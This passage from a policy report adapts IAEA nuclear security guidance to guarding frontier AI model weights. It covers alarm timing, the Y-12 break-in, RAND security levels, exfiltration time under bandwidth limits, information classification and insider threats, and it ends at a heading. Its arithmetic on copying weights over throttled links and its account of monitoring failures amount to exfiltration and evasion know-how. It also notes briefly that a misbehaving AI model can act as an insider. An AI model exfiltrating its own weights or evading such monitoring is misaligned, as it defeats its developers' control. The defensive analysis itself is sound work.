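The United States and China have begun to talk about some of these risks. On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

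By early October, only two weeks in, the dialogue appeared to have produced nothing public beyond the channel and the plan to meet again. Agreeing to talk does not commit either country to better security. The incident channel could still be useful before any baseline exists. If criminals stole a dangerous model from a company in one country, its government could warn the other to patch the software the model was good at attacking. Neither side would have to reveal how it guards its weights, but the government giving the warning would have to admit to a theft that the other might not have known about.

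## Turning the threat into protective measures

Once an operator knows what it has to protect and from whom, it can design its defences. In No. 27-G, the IAEA divides the work into three phases. The operator works out what the state's requirements mean for its own site, designs the defences, and then evaluates whether they would defeat the attackers in the design basis threat. If they wouldn't, the operator revises the design.

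### Detection, delay and response

A protection system has to notice attackers, slow them down and stop them, which the IAEA calls detection, delay and response. Bright lights and patrols may also deter some people, but the IAEA considers this effect difficult or impossible to measure, and visible defences are easier to plan around.

Detection is complete only when a sensor has reacted, an alarm signal has started and reached the people on duty, and they have worked out what caused it. Until then, they don't know whether the cause was a thief or an animal.

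Suppose thieves need 25 minutes to rob a plutonium store. They spend 5 minutes getting through the fence and across the yard, 5 breaking through the building's wall, 10 opening the vault, and 5 loading the plutonium and leaving. The guards need 13 minutes to assess an alarm and reach the vault.

| Where the first alarm goes off | Time the thieves still need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the fence, as they start cutting | 25 minutes | Guards arrive 12 minutes early |
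| At the wall, as they start breaking through | 20 minutes | Guards arrive 7 minutes early |
| At the vault door, as they start on it | 15 minutes | Guards arrive 2 minutes early |
| Inside the vault, after the door is open | 5 minutes | Guards arrive 8 minutes late |

If the only sensor is inside the vault, the operator might try to fix the problem by adding a second fence that takes ten minutes to cut. The robbery would then take 35 minutes, but the thieves would still need only five more minutes after the alarm went off. The IAEA therefore describes delay before detection as "of no value" for stopping an attack, although an outer fence may still deter people or keep a bomb farther away. Moving the sensor to the vault door would probably cost much less than the fence, and the guards would arrive in time.

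Real sensors sometimes miss people. Suppose the sensors at a site's fence, wall and vault door detect thieves 50%, 80% and 90% of the time. If the sensors fail independently, the thieves get past all three only 1% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). Now suppose roadworks add three minutes to the guards' journey, so that an alarm at the vault door would come too late. Only the other two sensors would help, and the thieves would succeed 10% of the time, ten times as often as before.

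In path analysis, analysts repeat this calculation for every plausible route into the site. The IAEA suggests rating the whole system by its weakest route, since attackers can choose which one to take. A vault with a half-metre steel door and a plasterboard ceiling would therefore be rated by its ceiling.

The method works less well against insiders. An employee may steal small amounts over days or weeks, and the gaps between thefts make adding up the minutes meaningless. The calculation also assumes that the guards will win once they arrive, and the operator has to test that assumption separately.

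### What a Category I site should have

Paragraphs 4.21 to 4.49 of No. 13 cover the protection of Category I and II material, and a technician working at a plutonium store would encounter many of the measures. She may not drive her own car into the inner area. The protected area has a barrier with sensors and as few gates as possible, and guards check her identity and search her bag before she enters.

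The inner area ideally has a single entrance. Guards search her again there, and the site keeps a record of everyone who goes in or has access to the keys. While she works, someone else is always watching, often under the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised and knowledgeable people to be present. When nobody is using the plutonium, it stays in a locked and alarmed strong room. Guards check her for plutonium when she leaves.

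The site should have a continuously staffed alarm station with backup power, and another way to do the station's job if an attack or accident disables it. Guards should be on duty around the clock, with more than one secure way to talk to the armed response force. Barriers should keep unauthorised vehicles at a distance from the inner area. Attackers should face a similar delay at every possible entry point, and the planned delay should take account of insiders as well as outsiders.

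Most of these measures have little effect alone. A strong room is useful only if staff in the alarm station have already detected the thieves, and detection is useful only if guards are close enough to respond. The operator therefore can't judge its security by checking that it has every item on the list.

### Mock attacks

For this reason, No. 13 recommends testing the whole system at Category I sites at least once a year, with exercises such as mock attacks. In a "force-on-force" exercise, trained people play the attackers described in the threat assessment or design basis threat and try to reach the target while the guards try to stop them. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center on the next revision of the recommendations, Revision 5 was the first to recommend holding these exercises regularly.

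Operators can also use computer simulations or talk through an attack in a tabletop exercise. These methods are cheaper and can cover many more scenarios, but the IAEA warns that they may miss practical problems and cannot fully replace field exercises. For example, a simulation might assume that a guard answers the radio. The IAEA also suggests considering independent expert review of the tests at Category I sites.

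### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year and was reputed to be one of the most secure facilities in the country. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists cut through three fences around Y-12's store of highly enriched uranium and defaced the building (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*).

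The sensors worked, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what happened after the alarms went off. One guard inside the building silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another broke the rules by checking the area with a movable camera, and missed the activists who had broken in even though they were in the picture. A fixed camera covering that spot had been broken for about six months. Guards heard the activists beating on the wall with a hammer and assumed they were maintenance workers.

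The first officer to reach the scene sat in his car answering a phone call from a supervisor, and noticed the activists only when they walked up and "surrendered". He didn't draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks.

The activists never got into the building, and they might have failed if they had tried to steal uranium. But the site had paid for delay and sensors, then lost the time these should have provided because nobody assessed the alarms properly. It had already given up some delay when it dropped plans for an extra barrier around the building. One official told the investigators that the building was strong enough without it, while others said the reason was money.

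Federal officials gave Y-12 high ratings, but they based them on quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. An outside review in May 2012 found that intruders would very probably be detected. The investigators didn't dispute that conclusion, but the review covered only the alarm system. Routine equipment tests checked that a device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. Officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody evaluated the failures' combined effect.

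When security equipment broke, the site often relied on a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. Officials said this was allowed to go on indefinitely, and some federal staff believed they no longer had the authority to make the contractor repair anything. A senior official suggested that frequent false alarms and overused substitutes may have made the guards complacent. One company ran the equipment and another ran the guards, so neither was responsible for making the two work together.

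During the inspection that followed the break-in, on the night of August 29, an inspector found a copy of the guards' knowledge test for the next day in a patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how the questions and answers had reached many of the captains, lieutenants and officers who might have to take it. The inspectors had sent the test to the contractor for comment, partly because federal officials at the site lacked the knowledge to review it. The guards' employer denied any intent to cheat, which the investigators found hard to believe. The Inspector General's office had reported a similar problem in 2004, when two guards saw simulations of an exercise in advance.

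In 2015 the inspector general reported that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but still had not developed the required method of managing its security and access systems as a whole, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.

An AI company could fail in a similar way. Suppose its software flags unusual outgoing traffic forty times a night, and nearly all the warnings are false. The engineer on duty may start closing them without reading them. The company would still pass a review that checks only whether the software raises a warning. In a better test, someone outside the monitoring team would send out a harmless dummy file at three in the morning, without telling anyone on the team beforehand, and time how long it takes for someone to cut the connection.

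### RAND's five Security Levels

The most widely used scale for protecting model weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. The scale starts from the attacker, as a design basis threat does. The report describes five classes of attacker, each with a rough budget, and defines a Security Level (SL) for each class. The table gives the resources of a typical operation in each class.

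| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
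| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Under RAND's definitions, a company at SL1 to SL4 can probably stop the attackers at its level, while a company at SL5 only needs defences that could plausibly stop them. The attackers' budget also grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, so a company that has reached SL4 may still be a long way from SL5.

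The researchers also list 38 ways to get at the weights and estimate how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. Irregular, their co-author's company, gives the same count in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *Picking AI's Brain* that the 38 fall into nine groups. These include running unauthorised software, misusing someone's login, entering a building, tampering with supplies and recruiting an employee. The list serves the same purpose as the set of routes in path analysis. A company that blocked 37 of the 38 routes against a criminal gang still wouldn't be at SL3 if the gang could use the last one.

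RAND's attacker classes are public and the same for every country, unlike a design basis threat. That makes them useful for an international baseline, since governments could agree that weights in a certain category need SL3 or SL4 without revealing intelligence. But the classes were fixed in 2024. An AI model that can do the work of several experts lets a small gang operate like a larger one, so a company whose defences could stop ten skilled people in 2024 may now need better ones to stay at SL3.

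The scale also covers only weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) has since done similar work for training methods and other research knowledge. It also has five levels and five classes of attacker, but 44 routes. The framework doesn't specify which insights deserve protection, because a developer has to weigh each one's value and potential for misuse against the cost of guarding it.

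### From levels to standards

A Security Level specifies which attackers a company should stop but not exactly how. RAND suggested measures for each level and called them preliminary. Several groups are now writing more detailed requirements.

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, brings together about 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and government to write a technical standard. Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in March, with an update in June. The standard has 43 controls in 10 families and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

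The standard is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal computer systems. An overlay selects controls from a catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. An organisation that already follows SP 800-53 can therefore reuse much of its paperwork and auditing. An international baseline might also have to map the controls to other catalogues, because many countries don't use SP 800-53.

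The first version covers what takes longest to put in place, mainly buildings, hardware and staff. A company can update its monitoring software in a week, but it can't quickly move a data centre whose walls are too close to a public road. Some requirements come close to what only governments can do, and the document identifies where companies may need state help.

NIST is also working on AI data centres, starting from its guidance on scientific supercomputers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July 2026 as draft SP 800-239, divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storing data, giving users access and managing the machines. It then looks for differences from a scientific supercomputer that create new risks. For example, an AI data centre may fetch documents from outside while it answers a customer's question, so its storage exchanges more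 data with the outside world.

The draft covers only the computing environment. A related project will cover the perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff. Guo and Tomlinson describe their analysis and recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines, so a regulator couldn't yet use the draft as a list of requirements. NIST took comments until September 25, 2026, and normally revises a draft before publishing a final version.

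RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts and connects them with "data diodes", hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Software on these connections follows rules that engineers have proved mathematically to work as intended. A building used only for running models is easier to secure than one where researchers also train new ones, much as a plutonium store is easier to secure than a plant that machines plutonium.

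Like nuclear rules, a baseline can require a result, such as SL4, or specific measures, such as the 43 controls. Measures are easier to inspect, but a company could have all 43 controls and still ignore its alarms, as Y-12 did. A baseline should probably require both the most important controls and regular mock attacks. The testers should have the same budget as the attackers the level is meant to stop, because a three-week test by two consultants would provide very little evidence about whether a company meets SL4.

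### The level developers have reached

There is little public evidence about how secure any particular AI company is. Companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses, and what they do publish is usually their own description of their defences.

The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5 and that, on the present course, SL5 will probably not be in place by the time AI systems can do AI research themselves. The task force exists to promote SL5, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but it also includes people who make decisions at AI companies. In its research insights, RAND wrote cautiously that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

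Anthropic gave one of the more detailed company accounts in May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections for its most capable model. It described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is roughly the aim of SL3. The statement is now more than a year old, and it doesn't cover how the installed controls performed against a serious attack.

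On a cautious reading, the strongest developers are aiming for about SL3, and nobody outside them can say whether they have reached it. Y-12 shows how much a company's own favourable reports can leave out. METR's template has a developer reach SL3 before building a model with serious cyberattack abilities, so it would work better if an independent party tested whether the developer had reached that level.

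### Using the size of the file as a wall

Limits on outgoing traffic slow a thief down much as the walls of a plutonium store do, and they can be set well below the ten megabits per second in the earlier example. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes about 93 days to copy at one megabit per second, compared with about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second.

RAND's 2024 report listed physical limits on bandwidth among the measures for SL5. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic and expected to tighten them over time. Such limits should be built into hardware if possible, because an attacker who controls the software could raise a limit set there.

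In a plutonium store, most of the delay comes before thieves reach the target, whereas with model weights it comes afterward, because an intruder still has to get the file out. The IAEA also accepts this kind of defence for Category I material. If guards can't keep thieves away from the plutonium, they can try to contain them before they leave the site.

Response is also much faster than in a nuclear plant, because cutting a connection can take seconds. The company's main problem is therefore detection. At one megabit per second, a thief has about 7.5% of the file after a week, and at one gigabit per second, the same share takes ten minutes. A person who reviews the traffic once a week can stop a theft over the slow connection, but the fast one needs an automatic cutoff, which will sometimes disconnect paying customers by mistake. Part of the file is probably of little use, since a model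 normally needs most of its weights to work properly.

A theft that takes 93 days gives defenders time to respond only if someone is monitoring for it. A slow theft may also be harder to spot, because a megabit per second is easy to miss in a large company's normal traffic. Monitoring has to add up the data that leaves over weeks, just as nuclear accountants look for grams that go missing over many shifts.

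The company also has to count every connection that could carry the weights out. If it keeps the weights in ten data centres and each has its own one-megabit connection, someone with access to all ten could collect the file in about nine days. It should also base the calculation on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful, because engineers can often store weights in half a byte each with little loss of performance. Storing them that way would cut the time over a single connection from 93 days to about 46.

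### What the limit costs

A connection limited to one megabit per second can still serve many customers, because text takes up little space. At about six bytes a word, it can carry roughly 20,000 words per second, enough for about 400 people receiving 50 words per second each. A company with 400,000 simultaneous customers would need a thousand such connections, each leading to its own group of chips, and would have to monitor all of them. Images and video take up far more space, so a model that produces them would need much faster connections.

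Researchers would notice the limit more. A researcher taking 50 gigabytes of measurements out of the protected system would wait more than four and a half days, instead of about seven minutes at a gigabit per second. Sending a new model to another data centre would take three months, so the company would need a separate approved way to move weights, perhaps an encrypted drive carried by two people. That channel would need at least as much protection as the connection, since thieves would prefer it.

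The company can reduce these burdens by bringing the analysis tools inside the protected system, so that researchers take out only a chart or a table. It can also limit the protected system to weights in the highest categories and let people experiment with small models elsewhere. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research insights will restrict remote work, travel and communication, and they think some measures would need government support and years of preparation.

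In No. 27-G, the IAEA also warns that staff may find ways around security measures that interfere with their jobs, and advises designers to understand the plant's work thoroughly first. A researcher who waits five days for her data may ask a colleague to make an exception to the limit, and a few dozen exceptions would leave the company with a fast connection again.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. They would build the facilities and train the staff in advance, but accept the slower research that comes with SL5 only when their models became dangerous enough to justify it. This would save researchers a great deal of time. But someone would have to decide early enough, probably against the wishes of people with a deadline, and switching would not recover weights that had already been stolen. The company would also have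 to rehearse the switch, for the same reason that Category I sites hold mock attacks every year.

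## Deciding which information stays secret

Every mock attack produces a list of the site's weaknesses, which would be at least as useful to thieves as it is to the operator. The IAEA therefore recommends in paragraph 3.54 of No. 13 that information about possible vulnerabilities be "highly protected". It also recommends that each state specify which other information needs protection, and how much (3.53), and punish people who break confidentiality (3.55). These paragraphs put Principle L into practice.

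The IAEA explains the method in *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), No. 23-G in the Series. A draft replacement, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), keeps most of that method but puts more emphasis on attackers who alter information or block access to it. In early 2026, *NST070*, a web page where the German nuclear safety organisation GRS tracks the revision, listed the draft at Step 12, a late stage that includes editing. The IAEA does not appear to have published the final version yet.

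### Finding the sensitive information

The IAEA suggests identifying sensitive information by asking which security or safety tasks depend on it and what an attacker could do with it. An operator may regard the settings of a safety control system as routine paperwork, but an attacker may find a weakness in them. Information about a fault in an unimportant system can also be sensitive if an important system has the same fault. The IAEA advises operators to protect information according to the worst harm that its misuse could cause.

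Harmless facts can also become sensitive when combined. Suppose a supplier's website names the sensors it installed at a plant, a job advertisement describes the guards' shifts, and a satellite photograph shows the gates. Someone who puts these together knows part of the secret security plan. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security* argues that AI makes this easier, because a language model can quickly combine scattered public facts and infer what is missing. The paper also notes that a thief can take information without removing it from the safe. Model weights are hard to protect for the same reason.

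The annexes list examples of what to protect and what may be public. These pairs come from the draft:

| Subject | Usually public | Usually protected |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A map showing its position and boundary | Drawings of the stores and their defences |
| Guards | The existence of a guard force | Numbers on each shift, weapons and deployment plans |
| Security exercises | The fact that the site holds them | The scenario and the results |
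| Response to an attack | The existence of a plan | The content of the plan |
| Material accounting | The site's total unexplained difference for the year | The size of loss that sets off an alarm |
| Waste | Total quantities and the names of storage sites | What a particular building holds |
| Transport | The general design of containers | Routes, times and resistance to attack |

A plant that handles plutonium powder never finds exactly the amount its records predict, because some sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. A thief learns very little from the yearly total of these differences, but if he learns that an alarm goes off when 500 grams are missing, he knows to take less than that.

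States can differ on which information to keep secret, and opinions change. In 2015 the IAEA listed the design of transport packages as sensitive, whereas the draft treats it as typically public.

### Judging the harm and choosing a class

Disclosure is the most obvious harm, but an attacker can also do damage by changing information. The IAEA's examples include someone altering the table that converts a sensor's signal into a temperature or pressure, and an insider editing the list of people allowed into a store. Losing access to information can be just as dangerous, for instance if nobody can open the response plan during an attack.

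Protecting against one of these harms can make another more likely. A locked cabinet keeps a plan from thieves but also slows down the people who need it. In the draft, the IAEA recommends putting accuracy and access ahead of secrecy when losing them would do more harm than a leak would.

Each piece of information then gets a class, which determines how strictly people have to handle it. The IAEA's example has three classes. Leaked "secret" information could help someone cause grave damage at a nuclear site, leaked "confidential" information serious damage, and leaked "restricted" information significant damage. The definitions also cover other harms, such as damage to diplomatic relations. Many states have a "top secret" class above these, but civil nuclear organisations almost never use it.

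Careful people could easily disagree about whether damage is grave or serious, so the authority responsible for information security should also write a guide with examples. There should be enough classes to separate very different information, but not so many that the system becomes cumbersome. Traditional labels reflect only the harm from disclosure, but an emergency telephone list might do little harm if stolen and a lot if it were wrong. As one solution, the draft suggests separate grades, such as "Secret-C" for confidentiality and "Restricted-A" for availability, but the IAEA warns that users may find them too complicated.

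### Who gets access

Under paragraph 3.54, people need both a reason to know the information and a trustworthiness check suited to its sensitivity before they get access. Passing the check does not entitle anyone to all information in that class. A welder who repairs the vault door needs the drawings of the door but not the guards' shift plan. Access should end when the person no longer needs the information.

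Abdul Qadeer Khan's case shows how much harm one person with access can do. In the early 1970s Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German uranium enrichment company. In 1974 he helped translate German documents about its newest enrichment centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and led the programme that made highly enriched uranium for its bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds, but punishing him would not have recovered the designs.

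Keeping information from people who need it also has drawbacks. The IAEA notes in the draft that engineers who don't receive important design details may build something that is unsafe or hard to operate. Warning other sites about an incident makes a leak more likely but may prevent a worse attack.

States also share sensitive information with one another, for example when a shipment crosses a border. The IAEA recommends an agreement that requires the recipient to protect the information according to the sender's rules. The agreement should take account of freedom of information laws, because in some countries a classification mark does not automatically exempt a document from release. Within an organisation, a single office should handle outside requests for information if possible. Otherwise, someone can put slightly different questions to several departments and combine the answers.

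### When secrecy should end

An organisation can usually relax a classification at any time, but tightening one may be pointless once many people have the document. The IAEA therefore advises organisations to consider this when they first classify information, and to set a default date for review. Protection can have a fixed end date if the information will soon lose its value to an attacker. For example, under 10 CFR 73.22 (FindLaw's copy), schedules for shipments of material such as spent reactor fuel lose their special protection 10 days after the last shipment in a series.

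Classifying too much information also does harm. It costs money, and the IAEA warned in 2015 that it can make the labels mean less to the people who use them. It can also hide things the public has good reason to know.

After 2001, American regulators became more cautious about releasing information. In 2005 the NRC issued guidance on withholding details that are unclassified but could help terrorists. It had already begun withholding almost all its documents about Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the company's plant. Nobody was hurt, but the liquid might have started a chain reaction.

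The New York Times reported in July 2007 that the accident had kept the plant closed for seven months and that the NRC had then changed its licence. The public had 20 days to ask for a hearing, but the notice of that right was marked "official use only". People learned of the leak more than a year after it happened, from the NRC's annual report to Congress. After criticism in Congress, the NRC released many of the documents.

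Much of the withheld material would not have helped a thief. A sensible rule would have been to withhold the few sentences describing where the uranium was and publish the rest.

### What can be public without helping attackers

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can read how the standard methods work, and thousands of experts have looked for flaws in them. A user can replace a leaked key in seconds, but replacing the method might take years.

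US rules protect details of a nuclear site's defences as "Safeguards Information", which is unrelated to IAEA safeguards. *Safeguards Information*, a Defense Department page on the category, lists examples including lock combinations, duress codes and patrol schedules, all of which a site can change after a leak. But the category also covers features of the site's design, which may take months to change.

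Physical defences therefore can't follow Kerckhoffs completely. In the earlier example of the plutonium store, an alarm at the vault door brought the guards 2 minutes before the thieves could leave. If the thieves learned the make of the door, bought one and practised until they could open it in 6 minutes instead of 10, the guards would arrive 2 minutes too late.

A store is badly protected if its security depends on nobody knowing the make of its door, since a former employee could tell the thieves. The operator should assume that attackers know the general design, and treat the secrecy of the details as an extra margin. If the store would still be secure after attackers read a general description of its layers of defence, the operator loses little by being open about them.

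The IAEA's own guides are the clearest case of information that can be public. No. 23-G is free to download, like No. 13, and the IAEA posted a 2024 draft of the revision online when it asked member states for comments. The intended readers include designers, suppliers and contractors all over the world, many of whom have no access to classified documents. A text that goes to every member state would also be very hard to keep secret. Publication carries some risk because an attacker could learn from the annex which documents are most worth stealing, but he could probably guess most of the list.

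### Applying the method to AI

A frontier AI company could apply the IAEA's questions to its own information. The classes in this table are suggestions and assume a model in the most dangerous category.

| Item | If disclosed | If altered | If unavailable | Suggested class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Others can run the model without its safeguards | A hidden change could affect every customer | The company has to train the model again | Secret |
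| Training methods | Rivals need less computing power for a similar model | Researchers build on false results | Researchers repeat expensive work | Depends on the method |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Some answers could serve as instructions for an attack | A dangerous model gets weak protection | Nobody can check the model's category | Conclusions public, dangerous answers secret |
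| Security architecture | Attackers can plan their route | Engineers trust defences that are not there | Engineers respond slowly to a theft | General design public, site details confidential, unrepaired weaknesses secret |

The weights are the easiest information to classify. Thousands of employees may use a model, but almost none of them need to copy the file, so a company can let people use the model while keeping the file inside the protected system. The company also needs a backup in case an attacker deletes or changes the weights, and the backup needs the same protection as the original.

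Training methods are much harder to keep secret, because many people need to know them and can remember them. The broad ideas may already be published, while a particular combination of settings may be very valuable. If a new method halves the cost of a $1 billion training run, a rival who learns it saves $500 million, which would justify strict protection. But if other companies will probably discover the method themselves within four months, and 300 researchers need it every day, extensive restrictions may cost more than they save. The company could restrict a few such methods to small teams for a fixed period and treat the rest as ordinary trade secrets.

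Test results contain several kinds of information, which should not all have the same secrecy class. If a model is good at breaking into computers, software makers, customers and governments need to know so that they can prepare. The company could publish that conclusion and the number of tasks the model solved, but the test questions should stay secret. If the model found a working attack on a common web browser, the record of it should stay secret until most users have the repaired version. A recipe that could help someone make a pathogen may never be safe to release.

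Altering the results is also a serious risk, because the company saves money if its model appears harmless. One remedy is to log every change to the results in a record that the testing team cannot edit, and to give the regulator a copy.

Kerckhoffs's principle works better for the security architecture around model weights than for that of a plutonium store. A company can announce that two people must approve each access to the weights and that hardware limits outgoing traffic. A thief who reads this still has to defeat both measures. The company should keep secret which employees can approve access, which connections are exempt from the limit and how much traffic sets off an alarm. It could also have an outside expert read its conference talks, job advertisements and suppliers' press releases together, to see how many of these secret details they reveal.

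### The case for classifying AI research

A company can enforce this kind of secrecy through contracts and trade-secret law, but these may do little to deter an employee who plans to move abroad. A company might also publish a dangerous method to attract good researchers. Arnold proposes making the most capable models and the methods behind them state secrets, which would add criminal penalties and take the decision to publish away from the company.

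Ordinary American classification doesn't cover most of this work, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Research that a company pays for itself usually falls outside it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a broader category, "restricted data", and the 1954 Act kept it. It covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb-usable material, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. On the government's traditional reading, even a physicist who works out a new bomb design privately creates restricted data as she writes.

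For AI, the main attraction of automatic secrecy is speed. A researcher can send a new method to a hundred colleagues in an afternoon, while an official might need weeks to decide whether to classify it. Automatic secrecy would cover the method from the beginning. It would also apply to every American developer, so a careful company would not lose researchers to one that let them publish more. Secrecy need not exclude private industry, since the 1954 Act let companies obtain permits to see restricted data for civilian work.

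### The case against

The main legal objection is free speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used no classified documents. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ever decided whether the law on restricted data can stop private citizens from publishing information they worked out themselves.

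A similar law for AI would probably face a stronger challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A paper describing a training method has an even stronger claim to protection. Model weights may have a weaker claim, since people don't read them to learn the author's ideas.

The category would also be hard to define. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and few people outside government had any use for the details. A law covering "all data concerning" the training of AI models would restrict much of what a university course teaches. It would bind American researchers but not Chinese ones, who could discover the same methods and publish them. Since open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months, even well-kept secrets may not preserve a long lead.

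Scientists would object that secrecy slows down work on safety. People outside the companies often find ways to make a model ignore its safeguards, and they can explain the weakness better if they know how the company trained it. A single technique can make a model both more capable and more obedient, so classifying it because it increases capability would also hide it from researchers who study obedience. If the people who train a model cannot tell their company's safety team how they did it, the safety team may test for the wrong problems.

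Classification would also make mistakes easier to hide. At Erwin, officials concealed an accident while trying to protect a fuel plant, apparently without intending to deceive anyone. An AI company, or a government running its own model, would have more reason to hide a bad test result. Inspectors with clearance could still see the result, but independent scientists could not point out what the inspectors had missed.

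These objections are strongest against a category as broad as restricted data and weaker against a short list of specific items, such as working attacks on unpatched software or the steps by which a model helped someone make a pathogen. Few researchers need these to study safety, and governments already have reason to keep similar material secret.

A law limited to such a list could also keep information from staying secret as long as nuclear information does. Most classified American documents become public by default after 25 years, but restricted data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, has no automatic end date. A secret about AI could expire after six months unless an official other than the one who classified it agrees to renew it, and the government could publish how many secrets it renews each year. Secrecy about the steps for making a pathogen would probably need renewing indefinitely,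 but most software attacks would lose their value once users had installed the fixes.

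## Insiders and checks on trustworthiness

Classifying a document doesn't protect it from someone who has permission to read it. NTI writes in its 2026 paper that insiders were involved in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. This excludes thefts that nobody noticed, and insiders are probably better than outsiders at going unnoticed.

The IAEA covers the subject in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (No. 8-G, Rev. 1), an update of a 2008 guide.

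### What makes an insider dangerous

Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders, which the IAEA calls access, authority and knowledge. A technician with access can walk up to the plutonium. A manager at headquarters may never visit the plant but can use their authority to issue a false delivery order. An engineer may know how to get around the alarms. Insiders can also wait for a good moment, such as a maintenance shutdown, or spread a theft over months.

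An insider can hold a job at any level or be a contractor, vendor or visiting inspector. The IAEA lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, and classifies insiders by what they are willing to do.

| Type of insider | What the person does | At a plutonium store | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting | Helps an attacker without knowing it | Gives away a password through a forged email | Installs a software tool that a spy has altered |
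| Passive | Only passes on information | Tells a gang when the guards change shift | Tells a spy which connection is exempt from the traffic limit |
| Active, non-violent | Uses stealth or deceit | Switches off an alarm or hides plutonium | Copies the weights under a false pretext |
| Active, violent | Is also willing to use force | Attacks a colleague who notices | Threatens the colleague who has to approve access |

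The IAEA expects passive and non-violent insiders to give up if they are likely to be identified. Records that show who did what can therefore deter them. They work less well against someone who plans to leave the country with what he has stolen, as Khan did with Urenco's centrifuge designs.

The SL5 Standard also counts a misbehaving AI model as an insider.

### Measures from hiring to response

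The IAEA starts with vetting. Before hiring someone, the operator should confirm the person's identity and qualifications and look for reasons for concern, such as heavy debts, an addiction or a desire for revenge. The operator should repeat the assessment during employment, and more often for a network administrator than for someone in human resources. An employee whose circumstances have changed might temporarily lose some access instead of the job.

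Operators should also divide areas, duties, working hours and information so that no single person can complete a theft. For example, one employee might take plutonium out of the vault, a second authorise the movement and a third record it. On computers, each person should have only the privileges their job requires.

The two-person rule works only if both people can see each other and the material, and both know the work well enough to recognise a wrong step. A guard who doesn't know what a normal measurement looks like is unlikely to notice a false one. Old friends may also stop checking each other, so the IAEA suggests rotating the pairs.

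Accounting can catch a thief who takes a little at a time. A technician who steals 50 grams of plutonium a week has 2 kg after 40 weeks, enough for Category I. If his colleagues and the exit detectors together have a 5% chance of noticing each theft, they have an 87% chance of noticing at least one over the 40 weeks, but only a 40% chance of noticing one in the first ten. A yearly stock count might come after he has finished. A count every four weeks would show 200 grams missing, provided the measurement errors were smaller than that.

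Staff should also watch for unusual behaviour. An insider may set off an alarm to see how quickly the guards come, or try a door he has no reason to open. The IAEA wants operators to consider such signs together, because each may seem trivial alone. It also suggests setting up false targets in computer systems, such as a folder with a tempting name that nobody needs for work, and investigating anyone who opens it.

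Challenging a non-violent insider is usually enough to stop a theft, but a violent one needs the same response as an armed intruder. Responders should allow for one of them being the thief, who may have reported a false emergency to distract the others. If they don't identify the insider during the theft, finding him later among hundreds of colleagues can be very hard.

### The sabotage at Doel-4

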